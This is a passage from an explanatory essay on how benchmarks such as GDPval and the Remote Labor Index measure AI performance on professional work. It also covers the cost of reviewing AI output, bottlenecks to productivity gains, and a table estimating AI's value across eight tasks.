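In a contest, much of the winner's gain is the loser's loss. The chip buyers get a slightly faster chip, but the $2 billion in sales mostly comes from the other company. The advantage also disappears if the rival buys the same AI. Trading works this way too, since a forecaster's profits depend on knowing more than whoever set the price. An AI's lead over human experts is therefore most valuable to the first firms that use it, and may be worth little to any of them once all their competitors use it too.

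### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to test AI on work that professionals are paid for. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and journalism (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task comes with reference files, requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document, and would take an expert about a day.

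For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, on a measure that counts a tie against a win as half an agreement. They may sometimes have recognised the AI from its style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

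The best model in that study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Later scores are much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives these:

| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI created the test and sells two of the models in the table, so independent results would be more convincing. In its favour, the original study ranked a competitor's model first.

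Unlike most jobs, the tasks also come with prompts that explain what the client wants and where to find the information, and they never require talking to colleagues or customers. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Later models may be better at this, but managers often leave out even more in ordinary requests.

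### What a win rate leaves out

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% counts ties as well as wins, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is better than the experts. A program that handed in an exact copy of the expert's work every time would score 100%.

Outright wins don't measure the size of the lead either. Suppose one AI finds $1 more in savings than the expert on every task, and another finds $1 million more on 60% of tasks and $1 less on the rest. The first AI's win rate is 100% and the second's is 60%, but a client would choose the second. Disagreement between graders also limits the win rate of a much better system, as it does for fiction.

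Patwardhan and colleagues say their measure has no upper limit because researchers can replace the human experts with stronger and stronger models. This helps to rank AI systems by the quality of their work, but a win rate doesn't measure how many steps the work took. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. But Astra needed only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

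*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, lists no GDPval score, but it reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, where Sol scored 18.1%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on which professional tasks a test includes and how it scores them.

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show what the better work is worth. For that, researchers would have to measure results, such as how much money a delivery plan saved or how many customers a brochure brought in.

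### The cost of checking

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts. But this counts only the time the model spent working, and somebody usually has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews its work and does the task herself if the model's version isn't good enough. If *w* is the chance that it is,

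expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time.

The published results imply that reviewing GPT-5's work takes an expert roughly 27% as long as doing the task herself. For a ten-hour task, GPT-5 needs about 7 minutes and the review takes 2.7 hours. GPT-5 succeeds 39% of the time, and the expert has to do the task herself the other 61%, which adds an average of 6.1 hours. The total is 8.9 hours, so a model that works 90 times as fast as the expert speeds her up by a factor of only 1.12. If she keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the factor is 1.39.

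A weak model can slow an expert down. GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as the experts, but its work was good enough only 12.5% of the time. An expert who kept retrying it would take more than twice as long as working alone.

If a model succeeded 85% of the time and everything else stayed the same, trying it once would cut the ten-hour task to about 4.3 hours. If it always succeeded, the task would still take 2.8 hours, nearly all of it spent on review. Beyond that, a better model would save more time only if its work were easier to check or so reliable that the expert could skip the review. The estimate somewhat understates the time AI saves because it leaves out the checking that people's work often needs too.

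Skipping the review is risky if rare mistakes are very expensive. When other experts rated the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they thought most of its work was usable or even better than the human's. But they rated about 3% of the losses, or nearly 2% of all tasks, as catastrophic, for example because GPT-5 gave a wrong diagnosis or advised fraud. If a catastrophic mistake costs $50,000, using GPT-5 without a review would cost about $900 per task in expected damage, while the average task in the subset was worth only about $400. The study gives no such rate for human experts, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 made catastrophic mistakes more often than they did.

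### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores on 240 freelance projects, mostly bought from people who had already done them for clients. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, music, games and data analysis. They took the professionals 29 hours on average (median 11.5) and cost $633 on average (median $200).

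Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned product. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed over 94% of the time, but chance alone could produce similar agreement. The best AI agent had an automation rate of only 2.5%, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement on obvious failures doesn't show that evaluators would agree about borderline work.

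The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest scores, which are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, says the top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1%, rather than 15.8%, in July 2026. Part of the gain came from better working conditions. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their work and sent it back for improvement.

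GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work probably explains more of this gap than the length of the projects, since success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall on projects that took humans longer. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, while many of the Index's freelance projects require using complicated design software and judging the result by eye. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished.

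An automated judge can miss this kind of failure unless it opens the model in the right program. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it until its average score for older AI systems matched the human evaluators'. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' score. It still ranked the systems in roughly the right order, so it could be used to track progress but not to estimate how much of the work clients would accept.

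Success rate and cost have to be considered together. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that each time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, counting failed attempts, which is more than the average professional charged. A client who knew in advance which projects the AI could do would pay at most $150 for each. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the $950 would fall to about $240 after one year, even if quality did not improve.

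### How sudden the change is

The jump from 2.5% to 15.8% may overstate how quickly the work itself improved. If an agent's animations get steadily better but most are still slightly below what a client would accept, its score barely rises. Another improvement of the same size can then make many of them acceptable at once.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for sudden jumps more directly. Experienced workers evaluated AI over 60,000 times on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. The researchers found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence that AI abruptly masters narrow groups of tasks. They chose tasks that language models can attempt, so the result may not apply to work such as 3D design.

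Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they say that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require contact with the client, though finding out what a client wants can be a large part of freelance work.

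### From more code to more software

When AI speeds up one part of a job, much of the gain may never reach customers. Suppose AI lets a software company's programmers write three times as much code. The company may release only slightly more software, because code has to pass reviews and tests first, and some of the extra code may go into experiments that the programmers abandon.

Each release may contain more than before, so counting releases could miss some of the benefit. But people have limited time for new software, and if every company releases more, the companies may mostly compete for the same users.

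This can happen however good the AI's code is, since even perfect code would not make reviewers read faster or give customers more time.

### The slowest step, and working around it

Economists apply the same reasoning as the bottleneck formula for drug development to whole economies. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may be limited by essential tasks that are hard to improve, however good machines become at the rest.

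Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once people automate a task, its cost and value tend to fall sharply compared with human labour. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but hardly anyone now pays for a single multiplication. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that machines can't yet do, including specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

The reply is that firms don't have to keep the old steps. Suppose a software team of eight people works four weeks a month, or 32 person-weeks. Each new feature takes two person-weeks to write, one to review and one to test with customers, so the team finishes eight a month. AI then makes writing the code instant.

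| What the team does | Person-weeks per feature | Features per month |
|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 4 | 8 |
| Uses AI, but reviewers and testers stay the same | 2 | 8 |
| Moves the programmers to reviewing and testing | 2 | 16 |
| Also redesigns its code so that reviews take half the time | 1.5 | 21 |

At first the programmers have idle time, but the team gains nothing else. The benefit comes from changing who does what, and then from changing the work so that the slow steps take less time. Economists can accept both changes without giving up their argument, because reviewing and testing still limit the team. But anyone who assumes the other steps will stay the same will greatly underestimate the eventual gain.

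Narayanan and Kapoor use the classic example of electricity to argue that AI's effects will be slow. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little at first. Large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, retrained workers and changed how they managed them. This took nearly 40 years from when Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

The history supports both sides, because reorganisation did produce the gains but took decades. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could spread faster because it may be able to adapt to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to adapt the job to the machine. New firms could also start with AI and take customers from older ones, without waiting for them to change. These are plausible reasons to expect the gains in less than 40 years, but steps such as a safety trial or a customer's decision would remain.

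Genewein and colleagues add that tasks which still need people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. If human review is the only thing delaying a $1 million product, a company will pay a lot for an AI that can do the review. The company may also be tempted to drop the review, which would raise output until a serious mistake gets through.

### Eight tasks compared

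The table applies these distinctions to eight tasks. M marks an estimate based on direct measurement, and J marks a judgement based on the nature of the task and evidence from similar work. The main limits are also judgements.

| Task | Main limit | Likely headroom in quality | Gain from speed or lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | It only has to be correct | Small (J) | Large (J) |
| Chip layout | Computation | Moderate to large (J) | Large, because engineers can try more designs (J) |
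| Advertising copy | Customers' tastes and attention | Moderate (J) | Large, because firms can test many versions (J) |
| Mammogram reading | What the image shows | Moderate: screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without (M) | 44% less reading work for radiologists (M) |
| Trial design | Missing knowledge | Moderate (J) | Small, because patients take time to recruit and treat (J) |
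| Contract negotiation | What the other side will accept | Small to moderate (J) | Moderate, mostly for contracts too small to justify a lawyer (J) |
| Stock picking | Chance and competing traders | Small (J) | Large for the first to act, small once rivals catch up (J) |
| Company strategy | Chance, missing knowledge and unclear goals | Unknown (J) | Small (J) |

Only the mammogram row is based on measurements. Its figures come from the Swedish screening trial, which tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone. Some of the extra cancers they found may have been harmless.

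Even a small advantage over experts can be valuable. A fund with $10 billion would gain $10 million a year from picking stocks that return 0.1 percentage points more, though it would take many years to distinguish so small an improvement from luck. A better trial design could also be worth far more than the time it saves, if it stops a company from spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug that doesn't work. Preparing a tax return better than an expert would gain or save little money, and the main benefit would be that more people could afford professional help.

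Researchers could replace some of these judgements with measurements fairly easily. An advertiser can show AI and human copy to randomly chosen customers and count the sales, and a chip designer can compare the speed, size and power use of two layouts. Company strategy is much harder to measure, because a firm usually follows one strategy at a time and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. To compare AI advice with human advice, researchers would need to randomly assign one or the other to many similar firms and follow them for years, and by then the AI would be out of date.
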